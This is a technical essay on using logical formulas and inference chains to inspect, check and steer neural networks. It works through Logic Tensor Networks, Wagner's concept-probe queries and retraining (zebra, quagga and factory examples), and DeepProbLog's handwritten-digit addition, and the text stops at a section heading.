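# Logical Constraints and Inference Chains for Auditing and Controlling Neural Networks

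## What logic can say about a neural network

Neuro-symbolic artificial intelligence combines neural networks, which learn from examples, with symbolic logic, in which people write down rules and derive conclusions from them. Some researchers in the field use this combination for oversight, attaching logical formulas to a network to examine what it has learned, to compute or check its answers step by step, and to make it follow rules that people have written. Logic appeals to auditors because a formula has an exact meaning and anyone can check a derivation line by line.

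A neural network is a long series of simple calculations. Its input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph. The first layer multiplies these numbers by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the products into several sums, and applies a simple function to each, such as one that turns negative values into zero. The next layer does the same to the results with its own weights, and so on to the last layer, which outputs the answer as numbers, such as 0.97 for "stop" and 0.03 for "go". During training, a program compares the network's answers with the correct ones for many examples and repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error.

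This procedure doesn't give any weight a meaning that a person could put into words. The network uses the same weights for every image, and each answer depends on millions or sometimes trillions of them at once, according to *Symbols and Neurons* (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, 2026), a review of symbolic methods for explaining deep networks. The review describes the 37th move that the Go program AlphaGo played in a game against Lee Sedol. David Silver of DeepMind, which built AlphaGo, admitted to having "no insight" into the choice until a much later analysis, even though his team had access to every weight in the program.

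### One rule, one chain

Logic works with sentences that are true or false. Its smallest parts are predicates, symbols that are true or false of an object: pedestrian(x) is true of a dashcam image x if the image shows a pedestrian. Connectives build longer sentences out of short ones. The usual signs are ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" (which includes "both"), → for "if … then" and ↔ for "if and only if". Quantifiers make a sentence general: ∀x means "for every x", and ∃x means "there is an x such that". With these signs a person can write down a traffic rule that Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, use as their running example, taken from a simplified version of a dataset of dashcam images. The car must stop if and only if there is a pedestrian or a red light:

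∀x ((pedestrian(x) ∨ red_light(x)) ↔ stop(x))

The double arrow combines two conditionals: if there is a pedestrian or a red light, the car stops; and if the car stops, there is a pedestrian or a red light. The second conditional matters because a car that never moves satisfies the first. For a single image, the three predicates can be true or false in eight combinations, four of which satisfy the rule: the car stops for a pedestrian, a red light or both, and goes when there is neither.

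Now take an image, a, that shows a red light and an empty crossing. An inference chain is a sequence of statements in which each is either a premise or follows from earlier ones by a stated rule. The chain for this image has five lines:

1. ∀x ((pedestrian(x) ∨ red_light(x)) ↔ stop(x)). Premise: the driving rule.
2. red_light(a). Premise: what the image shows.
3. pedestrian(a) ∨ red_light(a). From line 2, because a true sentence stays true when someone joins another to it with "or".
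4. (pedestrian(a) ∨ red_light(a)) → stop(a). From line 1, by applying the rule to image a and keeping one half of the double arrow.
5. stop(a). From lines 3 and 4, by the rule that from "if P then Q" together with P one may conclude Q. Logicians call it modus ponens.

The chain needs no information about pedestrians, since one red light is enough for line 3. Deriving permission to go requires both ¬pedestrian(a) and ¬red_light(a).

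Suppose a network receives the same image and outputs "go". Then red_light(a) is true and stop(a) is false, so the two sides of the double arrow differ and the output violates the rule. This verdict is stronger than "unusual" or "probably wrong" because lines 1 and 2 entail line 5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000) defines entailment to mean that the conclusion is true under every interpretation of the symbols that makes the premises true. An interpretation specifies which objects there are and which of them each predicate is true of. Premises entail a conclusion exactly when the premises and the negation of the conclusion cannot all be true together. A program called a solver can therefore establish entailment by searching for a way to make them all true and proving that there is none.

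Rules can also contradict one another. A set of sentences is consistent if one cannot derive both a sentence and its negation from it. In classical logic, a single contradiction makes the set useless because every sentence follows from it. Marconato and colleagues consider a second traffic rule for emergencies: if there is an emergency and no pedestrian on the street, the car may proceed. If this rule is read as an order to go and simply added to the first, the two don't conflict when there is no emergency. But in a scene with an emergency, a red light and an empty road, the first rule yields "stop" and the second "do not stop", so any conclusion follows, including that the road is full of pedestrians. Marconato and colleagues avoid the contradiction by adding a separate condition to each rule so that only one applies at a time.

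A valid derivation from consistent rules can still reach a false conclusion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives the example that all toasters are made of gold, everything made of gold is a time-travel device, and therefore all toasters are time-travel devices. The argument is valid because the conclusion would have to be true if the premises were. It is not sound, because soundness also requires true premises. In the driving chain, the steps in lines 3 to 5 are valid whatever the image shows, but line 2 can be false. The chain can still give the right answer when line 2 is false. If the image shows a pedestrian and no red light, a chain that starts from red_light(a) still correctly ends in "stop". A network that confuses pedestrians with red lights can therefore have an excellent record of correct answers, so such a record does not show that the premises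 are true.

### From pixels to premises

The driving rule can't supply line 2, because it does not mention pixels. Nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixel values, which is why engineers use a neural network. Marconato and colleagues describe neuro-symbolic predictors, a family of systems with two parts. A concept extractor, usually a neural network, maps the input to concepts, which are properties of the input that people have names for. An inference layer then maps the concepts to an answer according to the rules.

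In their example, the concept extractor receives a dashcam image and returns three probabilities: 0.9 for a red light, 0.2 for a pedestrian, and 0.1 for a green light. The simplest inference layer would round these, making "red light" true and the other two false, and then follow the chain above to "stop". Other inference layers calculate with the probabilities themselves or treat them as degrees of truth. The green light's probability does not affect the result because the driving rule does not mention green lights, which anyone can confirm by reading the rule. If a network went straight from pixels to "stop" or "go", we would have to investigate the network to show that green lights do not affect its output.

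The division also makes it possible to locate errors. If the car stops on an empty road with no light in sight, either the extractor returned a wrong concept or the inference layer misapplied the rule, and we can find out which by checking the concept values. But developers mostly train such systems on the final answers alone, because labelling every pedestrian and every light in the training images is expensive. Training alone then does not ensure that each concept represents what the developers intended by its name.

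### Inspectable, checkable, steerable

People who recommend logic as a means of oversight usually have one of three properties in mind, and they are easy to run together.

A system is inspectable if a person can check whether a given logical formula is true when the system's own estimates and outputs supply the values of the formula's predicates. For the driving system, one might check whether red_light(x) → stop(x) is true for every image in a test set.

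A system is checkable if a person or program can test each step that leads to an answer against a stated rule. For example, line 5 of the driving chain passes because it follows by modus ponens. The test does not check whether the premises are true.

A system is steerable if adding a formula to it brings its behaviour closer to satisfying that formula. For example, adding "stop for ambulances" to a steerable self-driving car makes it stop for ambulances more often, though not necessarily always.

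Many systems have one of these properties and lack another. Kamruzzaman and Islam (2010), in *Extraction of Symbolic Rules from Artificial Neural Networks*, trained small three-layer networks on standard classification problems, including breast cancer and diabetes, and derived from each network a list of symbolic rules describing how it classifies. The list makes the network inspectable to the extent that the two agree, but it does not make the network steerable, because deleting a rule leaves the weights unchanged. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez (2021), in *Neural-Symbolic Integration for Interactive Learning and Conceptual Grounding*, criticized the explanation methods of the time in general for this limitation. A user who discovered an undesirable property could only retrain the network and hope the property disappeared, and the explanation gave at best an indirect hint about what data to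 collect.

The opposite case is a network that developers penalise during training whenever its outputs break a rule. The network is steerable because changing the rule's formula changes the penalty, and so the behaviour after training. But the formula plays no part once training is over. The network computes its answer as any other network does, without an inference chain, so only the answer can be checked. When a language model writes out a proof, by contrast, a solver can check the proof and reject a bad line, but this doesn't show what the model would treat as true on another occasion or provide a way to change that.

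*A Survey on Neuro-Symbolic Auditing* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) similarly divides the subject into verification, traceability and correction, but it defines verification and correction more strictly. Verification means proving that a property holds for all possible inputs, as when a solver proves that a collision-avoidance network will issue a turn command whenever another aircraft comes within a set radius. Checking one chain for one image establishes far less and takes far less computation. The computation needed for such proofs grows exponentially with the network's depth and width, so they are infeasible for large language models unless the models are first drastically simplified. The survey also requires correction to work without full retraining, whereas steering can include further training.

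### Where logic attaches

Researchers can apply logical formulas to a neural network in four ways. First, they can study a trained network without changing its weights, by querying it, summarising it in rules or proving properties of it. Second, they can use formulas in training, for example through a penalty for broken rules. Third, they can use formulas to control the output, through an inference layer that derives the answer or a filter that overrides a forbidden one. Fourth, when a language model writes out its reasoning, they can use a program to translate the sentences into formulas and test whether each follows from those before it.

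Stan and colleagues sorted 273 studies published between January 2017 and June 2025 by a coarser scheme and counted 79 that extract symbolic knowledge from networks, 71 that inject it into them, and 123 hybrids in which neural and symbolic parts work together. After 2020 the hybrids and injection methods became more common, while extraction levelled off. The value of an explanation depends on where the logic attaches to the network. Rules that constrain an output can look the same on the page as a plausible path to that output that a method reconstructs afterwards, and Delvecchio, Molfetta and Moro (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, object that researchers call both "reasoning".

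Attempts to explain a program's reasoning through logical rules predate deep learning. MYCIN, a medical expert system of the 1970s, consisted of hand-written rules. A user could type WHY repeatedly to trace its reasoning up to the top-level goal, or HOW to trace it down other branches. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues gave a practical reason for such features: experts and laypeople are more likely to accept a program that can explain its actions. But MYCIN could show only which rule it had used, not why the rule was good medicine. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* points out that such rules condense underlying models of disease, and that only those models can justify them. When learned networks displaced hand-written rules, researchers tried to recover the lost transparency by combining networks with logic. In 1994 Towell and Shavlik's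 KBANN inserted if-then rules into a neural network and extracted rules from it, and in 1999 d'Avila Garcez and Zaverucha's CILP combined logic programming with backpropagation, the standard method of training networks.

### What an audit by logic takes for granted

An auditor who concludes from the five-line chain for image a that the car stopped for a good reason relies on five premises that the chain cannot establish.

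- The symbols are rightly grounded. Grounding is the link between a symbol and what it stands for, and in the driving system a network computation supplies it. If that computation also responds to brake lights, red_light(a) does not mean what the auditor takes it to mean.
- The steps are valid. This is the premise that logic is best equipped to test, provided that somebody has put the steps into formulas without changing their sense.
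- The displayed chain produced the answer. A system could arrive at "stop" by some other route and print the five lines next to it. Guo and colleagues make it a condition of transparency that an explanation reflect the computation the model actually performed.
- The rules state what people want. The driving rule, taken at its word, forbids the car to stop for a fallen tree: there is no pedestrian and no red light, so "if and only if" requires it to go.
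- A person can read them. Five lines are no trouble, but a working system may have thousands of rules and chains to match, and Stan and colleagues found that few studies in their collection had tested explanations on human subjects.

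## Questioning a trained network in logical formulas, and revising it

To inspect a trained network with a logical formula, an auditor has to reconcile the predicates of classical logic, which are either true or false, with the network's outputs, which are numbers such as 0.97. *Logic Tensor Networks* (Badreddine, Serafini and colleagues, 2021) keeps the numbers and adapts the logic to them by giving every formula a degree of truth from 0 to 1, which a program calculates from the network's outputs. Rounding each output to 0 or 1 instead would hide the difference between 0.51 and 0.99. It would also make training harder, because a slight change to a weight usually leaves a rounded value the same, so the training program gets no information about which changes would help.

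### Calculating a degree of truth

A predicate in a Logic Tensor Network is a function that takes an object, represented as a list of numbers, and returns a number from 0 to 1. For example, zebra(x) can be an image classifier's output for the class "zebra". The variable x ranges over a finite list of examples, such as the images in a test set.

The connectives become arithmetic. If formula A has the degree of truth a, and formula B has b, then:

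- ¬A has 1 − a
- A ∧ B has ab
- A ∨ B has a + b − ab
- A → B has 1 − a + ab

When a and b are exactly 0 or 1, these expressions give the same results as classical logic. The expression for the implication can be rewritten as 1 − a(1 − b). The product a(1 − b) measures how badly an example breaks the rule, since it is large when the condition is true and the conclusion is false.

Other arithmetic would agree with classical logic just as well, such as taking the smaller of a and b for "and". Badreddine and colleagues prefer the product because training works better with it. If the two values are 0.3 and 0.4, raising either one raises the product, but raising the 0.4 leaves the minimum at 0.3, so a training program using the minimum would work on only the smaller value.

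"For all" requires a way to combine the values of many examples into one. In classical logic a single counterexample makes a "for all" sentence false, which would be too strict for noisy data. Badreddine and colleagues use a generalised mean of the errors, where the error e of an example is its distance from full truth, 1 minus its value. For n examples the degree of truth is

1 − ((e₁ᵖ + e₂ᵖ + … + eₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

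The user chooses p. With p = 1, the result is the plain mean of the values. With p = 2, the program squares the errors, averages the squares and takes the square root, so one large error counts more than several small ones that add up to the same amount. As p grows, the result approaches the value of the worst example.

Take the rule that every striped equine (a member of the horse family) is a zebra, ∀x (equine(x) ∧ striped(x) → zebra(x)), and four images with invented values:

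| Image | equine | striped | equine ∧ striped | zebra | whole implication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult zebra | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.91 |
| Brown horse | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.0 | 0.90 |
| Teapot | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.00 | 0.0 | 1.00 |
| Zebra foal in shade | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.1 | 0.28 |

For the foal, the implication is 1 − 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28. The four errors are 0.09, 0.10, 0 and 0.72. Their squares average 0.134, and the square root of that is 0.37, so with p = 2 the rule's degree of truth is 1 − 0.37 = 0.63. A plain mean would give 0.77, and p = 10 would give 0.37.

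A training program can also adjust the network's weights to raise the combined degree of truth of all formulas in the knowledge base. Because the arithmetic is smooth, the program can calculate how a slight change to each weight would affect the result. Ordinary labels can be treated as formulas too. For example, a photograph labeled "zebra" contributes the formula zebra(photo).

But the program can raise the value of an implication by making the conclusion truer or the condition falser. For the foal, it could raise the zebra score, as the user intends, or it could teach the network that the animal isn't a striped equine. The wrong correction raises the foal's value slightly faster, at a rate of 0.9 for a small decrease in "equine and striped", compared with 0.8 for a small increase in the zebra score.

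### Turning example images into a predicate

An image classifier with a "zebra" class supplies zebra(x) directly, but it usually has no output for "striped". *Reasoning About What Has Been Learned* (Wagner, 2022) builds the missing predicates with linear probes. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes as input a hidden layer's activations, the numbers that the layer computes for an image.

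To make a probe for stripes, the user collects images that show stripes and images that don't. A program runs them through the network and records the activations at one layer, usually the last one before the part that assigns classes. Without changing the network's own weights, the program then fits one new weight for each neuron in that layer, so that the weighted sum is high for the striped images and low for the others. A final function maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. The result is a predicate, striped(x), that has a value for any image, including new ones.

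This lets users ask about concepts that nobody labelled in the original training data. It works only if the network distinguishes the concept, so Wagner discards a concept when its probe classifies fewer than 85% of the examples correctly.

Wagner took the idea from TCAV, a method that Kim and colleagues published in 2018. TCAV also trains a linear probe, but then calculates how sensitive the network's score for a class is to shifting the activations in the direction of the concept. It produces a separate score for each concept, so unlike a formula, it can't express that a zebra is both striped and equine. On 30 images of zebras, Wagner also found that TCAV scores for the same concept varied considerably between nine layers of one network, while the degree of truth of zebra(x) → striped(x) stayed stable. For an image with a zebra score near 1, the implication has nearly the same value as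 striped(x), so the stability mostly shows that a probe can detect stripes equally well at every layer.

### The zebra and the quagga

Wagner tested the method on GoogLeNet, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. He made probes for four concepts (stripes, dots, zigzags and the horse family) from 150 images of each and an equal number of negative examples. He then queried the rule from the worked example, that striped equines are zebras. Its degree of truth across 3,000 ImageNet images was 0.98, so he concluded that GoogLeNet classifies any striped, horse-like object as a zebra. *A neurosymbolic approach to AI alignment* presents the same experiment as a way for people to bring a network into line with their values.

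To find an exception, he gave the network an image of a quagga, an extinct animal with a brown, striped coat. The probes identified it as equine and striped, and GoogLeNet classified it as a zebra. This was reasonable, since zoologists regard the quagga as a subspecies of the plains zebra. The experiment tests whether a formula can make the network distinguish quaggas from zebras for a hypothetical user who wants them kept separate.

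The formula required probes for two more concepts, "black and white" and "colourful", which Wagner set up so that their values for any image add up to 1. He then added the rule that striped equines that are not black and white are not zebras:

∀x (equine(x) ∧ striped(x) ∧ ¬black_white(x) → ¬zebra(x))

Five training iterations raised the rule's degree of truth from 0.09 to 0.94 and lowered the quagga's zebra score to 0.08. The network could also have satisfied the rule by no longer recognizing the quagga as a striped equine, but the value of equine(x) ∧ striped(x) for the quagga was still 0.97. For this one image, at least, retraining changed the conclusion and left that part of the condition intact.

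Wagner does not report measuring side effects on other classes, or how many ordinary zebras the network still recognised. A rule about stripes and colour could plausibly affect tigers, or zebras in orange sunset light. *A neurosymbolic approach to AI alignment* criticises ordinary retraining because it often leads to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of what a network learned earlier. A test on the other 999 classes in the standard version of ImageNet would have shown whether retraining with a formula avoids this.

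It is also unclear which images the 0.09 and the 0.94 refer to, although we can narrow it down. A photograph of a teapot satisfies the new rule almost completely, because the rule's condition is false for it. For the average to be as low as 0.09 with p = 2, at least 83% of the images must have violated the rule. So Wagner must have computed the 0.09 mostly on images that the probes classified as striped equines without black-and-white coats and GoogLeNet classified as zebras. If the 0.94 comes from the same set, the retraining worked on the images it was aimed at, but we don't know how it affected all others.

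### Query, revise, retrain

The quagga experiment is one round of a cycle that Wagner proposes as a general procedure:

1. Train a network on labelled data, with or without formulas in the knowledge base.
2. Query it with formulas about behaviour that matters, such as how it treats a certain group or an edge case.
3. If a formula that ought to hold falls below a threshold that the user has chosen, add it to the knowledge base.
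4. Resume training from the saved weights, with the enlarged knowledge base as the target.
5. Query again, and stop when satisfied.

The user has to think of the right queries, which Wagner acknowledges as a disadvantage. Someone who never suspects that a network reacts to snow won't ask about snow. He therefore recommends also using other explanation methods, such as those that highlight the influential parts of an image, and turning whatever looks suspicious into a formula. In experiments on fairness, an explanation method showed that a classifier used an income variable differently for men and women, and he then added formulas to counter this.

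In *Neural-Symbolic Reasoning Under Open-World and Closed-World Assumptions*, Wagner and d'Avila Garcez ran the cycle for several rounds on a family tree of 17 people. They gave the network 22 facts about who is whose parent, and it had to learn who is whose ancestor from formulas alone. In the first round, the knowledge base contained only four formulas. According to Wagner's thesis, the network satisfied them almost perfectly, with a combined degree of truth that rounds to 1. It found every true ancestor, but only 43% of the pairs it marked as ancestor and descendant were correct.

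The network had satisfied its formulas by marking far too many pairs as ancestor and descendant. "Every parent is an ancestor" remains true if nearly everybody is an ancestor of everybody else. Over the next three rounds Wagner added more formulas, including some that imply that certain people are not ancestors of others. By the fourth round 84% of the marked pairs were correct, and the network still found 93% of the true ones. It had become much more accurate, but the combined degree of truth had dropped to 0.945 because the later knowledge base was harder to satisfy.

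### When the condition is false

In the worked example, the teapot had the highest value of the four images, even though it has nothing to do with zebras. An implication is true in classical logic whenever its condition is false, and the arithmetic of Logic Tensor Networks preserves this. Irrelevant examples do no harm in classical logic, because a single counterexample still makes the "for all" sentence false, but they dilute the counterexamples when the values are averaged.

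Suppose a test set contains 90 teapots and ten striped equines, and the network calls none of the ten a zebra. The rule that striped equines are zebras then fails every time it applies. The rule has the value 1 for each teapot and 0 for each equine, so its plain mean is 0.90. Its squared-error mean is 1 − √0.1, or about 0.68.

The choice of average therefore affects how much we can conclude from GoogLeNet's 0.98. Wagner's general method uses the mean of errors for "for all", but he describes the setting for this experiment only as a generalised mean with p = 2. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez define that term as the square root of the mean of the squared values, not errors, which is more lenient than a plain mean.

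| Average | Value with 90 teapots and 10 counterexamples | Complete counterexamples that 0.98 allows among 3,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Squared errors | 0.68 | 1 |
| Plain mean | 0.90 | 60 |
| Squared values | 0.95 | 118 |

Even the strictest of these is only as informative as the images. Wagner doesn't report how many of the 3,000 showed striped equines. In a random sample from 1,000 classes of similar size, about three would show zebras. If GoogLeNet had missed all three and made no other error, the squared-error mean would still be 0.97 and the plain mean 0.999.

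Badreddine and colleagues address this with what they call guarded quantifiers. A guard is a yes-or-no condition that removes examples before the program takes the average. With the guard "equine and striped above 0.5", the 90 teapots are removed and the degree of truth falls from 0.68 to 0. In the worked example, the guard leaves the adult zebra and the foal, and the value falls from 0.63 to 0.49. The guard also creates a problem when no example passes it, because "for all" then has the value 1 by definition. An auditor therefore needs to see the number of relevant examples next to the degree of truth.

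Long conditions make the problem worse. Each clause added with "and" multiplies the condition's truth value a by a number no greater than 1, so the violation a(1 − b) shrinks or stays the same. A rule with five conditions is thus always at least as true as the same rule with only two of them.

Hempel's raven paradox, from 1945, is a philosophical version of the difficulty. "All ravens are black" is equivalent to "everything that is not black is not a raven", so it seems that a white shoe should count as evidence that ravens are black. Wagner discusses the paradox because van Krieken and colleagues had found that most versions of fuzzy implication mainly train a network to classify ravens as black and seldom train it to classify white things as non-ravens. He proposes adding the second sentence as a separate formula and supplying images of non-ravens in various colours. With the implication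 1 − a + ab, however, the two sentences always have the same degree of truth, so the extra formula would only count the rule twice, and any improvement would have to come from the extra images.

There is evidence that negative examples help. In a second experiment, Wagner and d'Avila Garcez gave a network 22 facts such as "dogs are mammals" and had it infer all the subclass relations among 24 classes. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its answers that are correct with the share of correct answers it finds, rose from 0.64 to 0.97 when they added a list of relations that do not hold. But they made this list by deriving the complete hierarchy and taking every relation outside it, so the negative examples came from a program that had already solved the task. Prolog, a logic programming language, scored a perfect 1 on the same task without a network.

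### Where degrees of truth depart from logic

Formulas that are equivalent in classical logic often have different degrees of truth here. The sentence "if it is a zebra, it is a zebra" is always true in classical logic, but for an image with a zebra score of 0.5, its degree of truth is 1 − 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. Repeating a condition also changes the value: if "striped" has the value 0.9, "striped and striped" has 0.81. Badreddine and colleagues point out that with some averages, the value even depends on the order of two "for all" quantifiers. Auditors who report a degree of truth therefore also have to report the exact wording of the formula, and a user with an interest in the outcome could choose the wording that scores best.

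Inference also changes, because modus ponens can fail. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez define a network as proving a formula if the formula's degree of truth exceeds a threshold, which the user sets at 0.5 or higher. In the driving rule from the previous section, if red_light(a) is 0.6 and stop(a) is 0.3, the implication red_light(a) → stop(a) has the value 1 − 0.6 + 0.18 = 0.58. With the threshold at 0.5, the network proves that there is a red light and that a red light means stop, but it does not prove that the car should stop.

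Higher thresholds make the gap smaller. If both premises have truth values of at least 0.95, the conclusion has a truth value of at least 0.947. These losses can accumulate over a long chain. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez use a symbolic program to derive what follows from a set of formulas, then count how many of these conclusions the network also "proves". This is a reasonable test of how logically a network behaves on the chosen cases, but it differs from ordinary proof, in which the premises guarantee the conclusion.

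*A neurosymbolic approach to AI alignment* notes that the quantifier "for all x" is also narrower here than in logic, since it covers only the available examples rather than a possibly infinite set. Even if a formula is completely true over 3,000 photographs, the next one could be a counterexample.

### Whether the network uses the concept

Even a probe that scores perfectly on well-chosen images shows only that a layer contains the information needed to recognise stripes. The rest of the network may not use this information when it classifies an image as "zebra".

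Most photographs of zebras also show grass. A network that recognises many kinds of scenes will probably register grass somewhere in its hidden layers, so a probe for grass would succeed, and zebra(x) → grass(x) would have a high degree of truth. This would happen even if the zebra score depended only on stripes and stayed the same for a zebra in a car park. Likewise, a high degree of truth for zebra(x) → striped(x) shows only that the two scores are high together, although Wagner interprets the formula as showing how important stripes are for the classification.

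Showing that the network uses stripes to score zebras requires an intervention that changes the stripes, or the network's internal representation of them, and tests whether the zebra score changes. TCAV's sensitivity calculation approximates this test, and Wagner replaced that calculation with logic. His retraining experiment can't take its place, because it shows that training can make the zebra score depend on colour from then on but provides little evidence of what the score depended on before.

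Wagner found better support in an experiment where he knew the answer beforehand. He recreated a well-known demonstration by training a classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies on 80 photographs, with snow behind every wolf and none behind any husky. He then made a probe for snow and queried the classifier on 1,000 ImageNet images. Both "if wolf, then snow" and "if snow, then wolf" had high degrees of truth, so the queries revealed the shortcut he had planted. This kind of result is more convincing when the test images include huskies in snow, because they separate the animal from its background. The classifier may still have reacted to any white surroundings, and a probe that responds to both snow and white walls would not reveal the difference.

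Wagner concedes that logical connectives only approximate how concepts interact inside a network. He stresses that the method can't explain anything in terms of concepts the network hasn't learned.

### Queries to a larger model

The largest model in these experiments is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million image-caption pairs and released in 2021. *A neurosymbolic approach to AI alignment* leaves applying the cycle to large language models for future research.

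As a standard for "truly explainable" AI, Doran and colleagues had proposed the example of a system that justifies calling an image a factory by pointing to machines, boxes and a concrete floor. Wagner reproduced this example with CLIP. Using probes built from 100 images per concept, he queried CLIP on 2,000 ImageNet images. "Machines, concrete and boxes imply a factory" had a degree of truth of 0.97. In the other direction, "a factory implies machines" had 0.92, "a factory implies concrete" 0.86 and "a factory implies boxes" 0.46.

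These numbers are hard to interpret without a fixed standard. Wagner takes the 0.97 to mean that CLIP recognises a factory whenever it detects all three features, and the 0.92 to mean that it does not rely on machines as a shortcut for recognising factories. He draws opposite conclusions from scores that differ by only 0.05, even though the rule with three conditions was bound to score higher than the same rule with fewer.

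CLIP can also compare an image with a written description, so the user doesn't have to collect example images. In a second version of the test, Wagner described the concepts in words and took alternatives from ConceptNet, a public database of how everyday terms relate to one another. For "concrete floor" the alternatives were wooden, tiled and linoleum floors. CLIP distributes a total of 1 among the descriptions according to how well each fits the image. For the factory photograph it assigned 0.68 to linoleum, 0.32 to concrete and almost nothing to wood or tiles. Without linoleum among the alternatives, the value of "concrete floor" for the same photograph would have been close to 1.

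## Systems that compute their answer through an inference chain

A neuro-symbolic predictor, such as the driving system, uses its formulas to compute its answer, unlike GoogLeNet and CLIP, which computed theirs without the formulas Wagner used to query them.

*The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (Derkinderen, Manhaeve and colleagues, 2025) calls a rule with this role a definition. If developers treated the driving rule as a constraint instead, they would train a separate network output for "stop" and penalise it whenever it disagreed with the estimates for pedestrians and red lights. That output could still disagree with the estimates after training. When the rule is a definition, it alone sets the value of "stop" from the estimates, so they cannot disagree.

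### From uncertain facts to the probability of an answer

*Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2019) describes a programming language that treats each output of a neural network as the probability that a fact is true, whereas Logic Tensor Networks treat outputs as degrees of truth. In principle, DeepProbLog derives an answer from every combination of true and false facts, then adds up the probabilities of the combinations that give the same answer.

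The driving network estimated a probability of 0.9 for a red light and 0.2 for a pedestrian. The probability of both is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, of a red light alone 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, of a pedestrian alone 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, and of neither 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. The first three combinations entail "stop", so the probability of "stop" is 0.18 + 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.92. The program needs only two rules, "stop if there is a pedestrian" and "stop if there is a red light". It needs no rule for going, because a logic program treats as false anything it cannot derive.

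For facts with the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the general formula is

P(answer) = Σ_F ∏_{i in F} pᵢ × ∏_{i not in F} (1 − pᵢ)

F is a set of facts that are true while all others are false. The sum Σ runs over every F that, together with the rules, entails the answer. For each F, the products ∏ multiply the probabilities that its facts are true by the probabilities that all other facts are false.

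Some concepts have more than two values. An image of a handwritten digit shows exactly one of ten digits, so the network distributes a total probability of 1 among them. Valentin, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *DPNL*, give the formula in a form that covers both cases:

P(y | x) = Σ_{c: S(c) = y} P(c₁ | x) × P(c₂ | x) × … × P(cₖ | x)

Here x is the input, y is an answer, and c assigns one value to each of the k concepts. The rules define the function S, which turns concept values into an answer.

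Both formulas multiply probabilities, which assumes that the concepts are independent given the input. If the pedestrian and the red light tend to appear together, the true probability of "stop" could be as low as 0.9, and if they tend to exclude each other, it could be as high as 1. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) stress in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* that independence is a modelling choice and that other systems represent such dependencies directly.

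### Adding two handwritten digits

The standard test for these systems is to add two digits from MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten numerals. Each pair of training images is labeled with its sum but not with the individual digits. The DeepProbLog program has two lines. One declares that a network supplies the probability of each digit for an image. The other defines the answer as N₁ + N₂ if the first image shows N₁ and the second shows N₂.

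Suppose the network reads the first image as 3 with probability 0.8 or 8 with probability 0.2, and the second as 5 with probability 0.9 or 0 with probability 0.1. There are four combinations:

| First digit | Second digit | Sum | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 8 | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 |
| 8 | 5 | 13 | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 |
| 8 | 0 | 8 | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 |

The sum 8 has two derivations, so its probability is 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. The arithmetic of Logic Tensor Networks would give 0.72 + 0.02 − 0.72 × 0.02, or about 0.726. It subtracts the overlap that two independent events would have, although the first image can't be both a 3 and an 8.

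The same calculation trains the network. If the correct sum is 8, a small increase in the first image's probability of being a 3 raises the probability of the correct answer by 0.9 times that amount. The same increase in its probability of being an 8 raises the probability of the correct answer by only 0.1 times that amount. Training therefore pushes the network towards reading the image as a 3, even though nobody has labelled it.

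Now suppose that the images really show 8 and 5. The system answers 8, but the correct sum is 13. An auditor can see that the answer depends almost entirely on reading the first image as a 3. The auditor can tell that this reading is wrong without looking at the images, because no single digit added to 3 makes 13. If the auditor sets the first digit to 8, the system recalculates and returns 13 with probability 0.9. Arithmetic won't always identify the error. If the correct sum were 9, either digit could be wrong, and someone would have to look at the images. An ordinary network that maps the two images directly to one of 19 sums produces no digits to check or correct. Marra and colleagues point out that people can also use such corrections to train the network further, so that it doesn't repeat the mistake.

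### Accuracy against ordinary networks

The rules also reduce what the network has to learn. An ordinary network has to learn the sums of 100 combinations of digits, while DeepProbLog's network only has to tell ten digits apart. In experiments that Manhaeve and colleagues published in 2019, DeepProbLog gave the correct sum for 97.2% of test pairs after training on 30,000 pairs, compared with 93.5% for an ordinary network. With 3,000 training pairs, the scores were 92.2% and 78.3%. With 300, they were 67.2% and 23.6%, though DeepProbLog's result varied widely between runs.

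When DeepProbLog's network, trained on single digits, was put into a program for adding two-digit numbers, it answered 93.4% of the problems correctly without further training. An ordinary network trained on 15,000 two-digit problems reached 60.9%. In another experiment, with 80% of the training labels replaced by random numbers, DeepProbLog's accuracy fell to 46.4%, but it rose to 73.2% when the program was extended to allow for random labels. The extended program also estimated the share of random labels at 80.3%. Both experiments are evidence of steerability, because changing the program changed what the system did or learned.

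*NeSyCat Torch* (2026) reports 94.6% accuracy on single-digit sums after training on 3,000 pairs, with about 97% of the digits read correctly. At that rate, both digits in a pair are right about 94% of the time, so nearly all the errors come from the network misreading digits. On a harder task, deciding whether a 4 × 4 grid of handwritten digits obeys the rules of Sudoku, Valentin and colleagues reached 91.2%. Guessing would give about 50%, and an ordinary network reached 51.5% in a 2023 experiment.

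The ordinary networks in these comparisons are small and specialised, so the results are weak evidence of how the systems would compare with current large models, which have been trained on enormous numbers of images.

### Counting the ways to reach an answer

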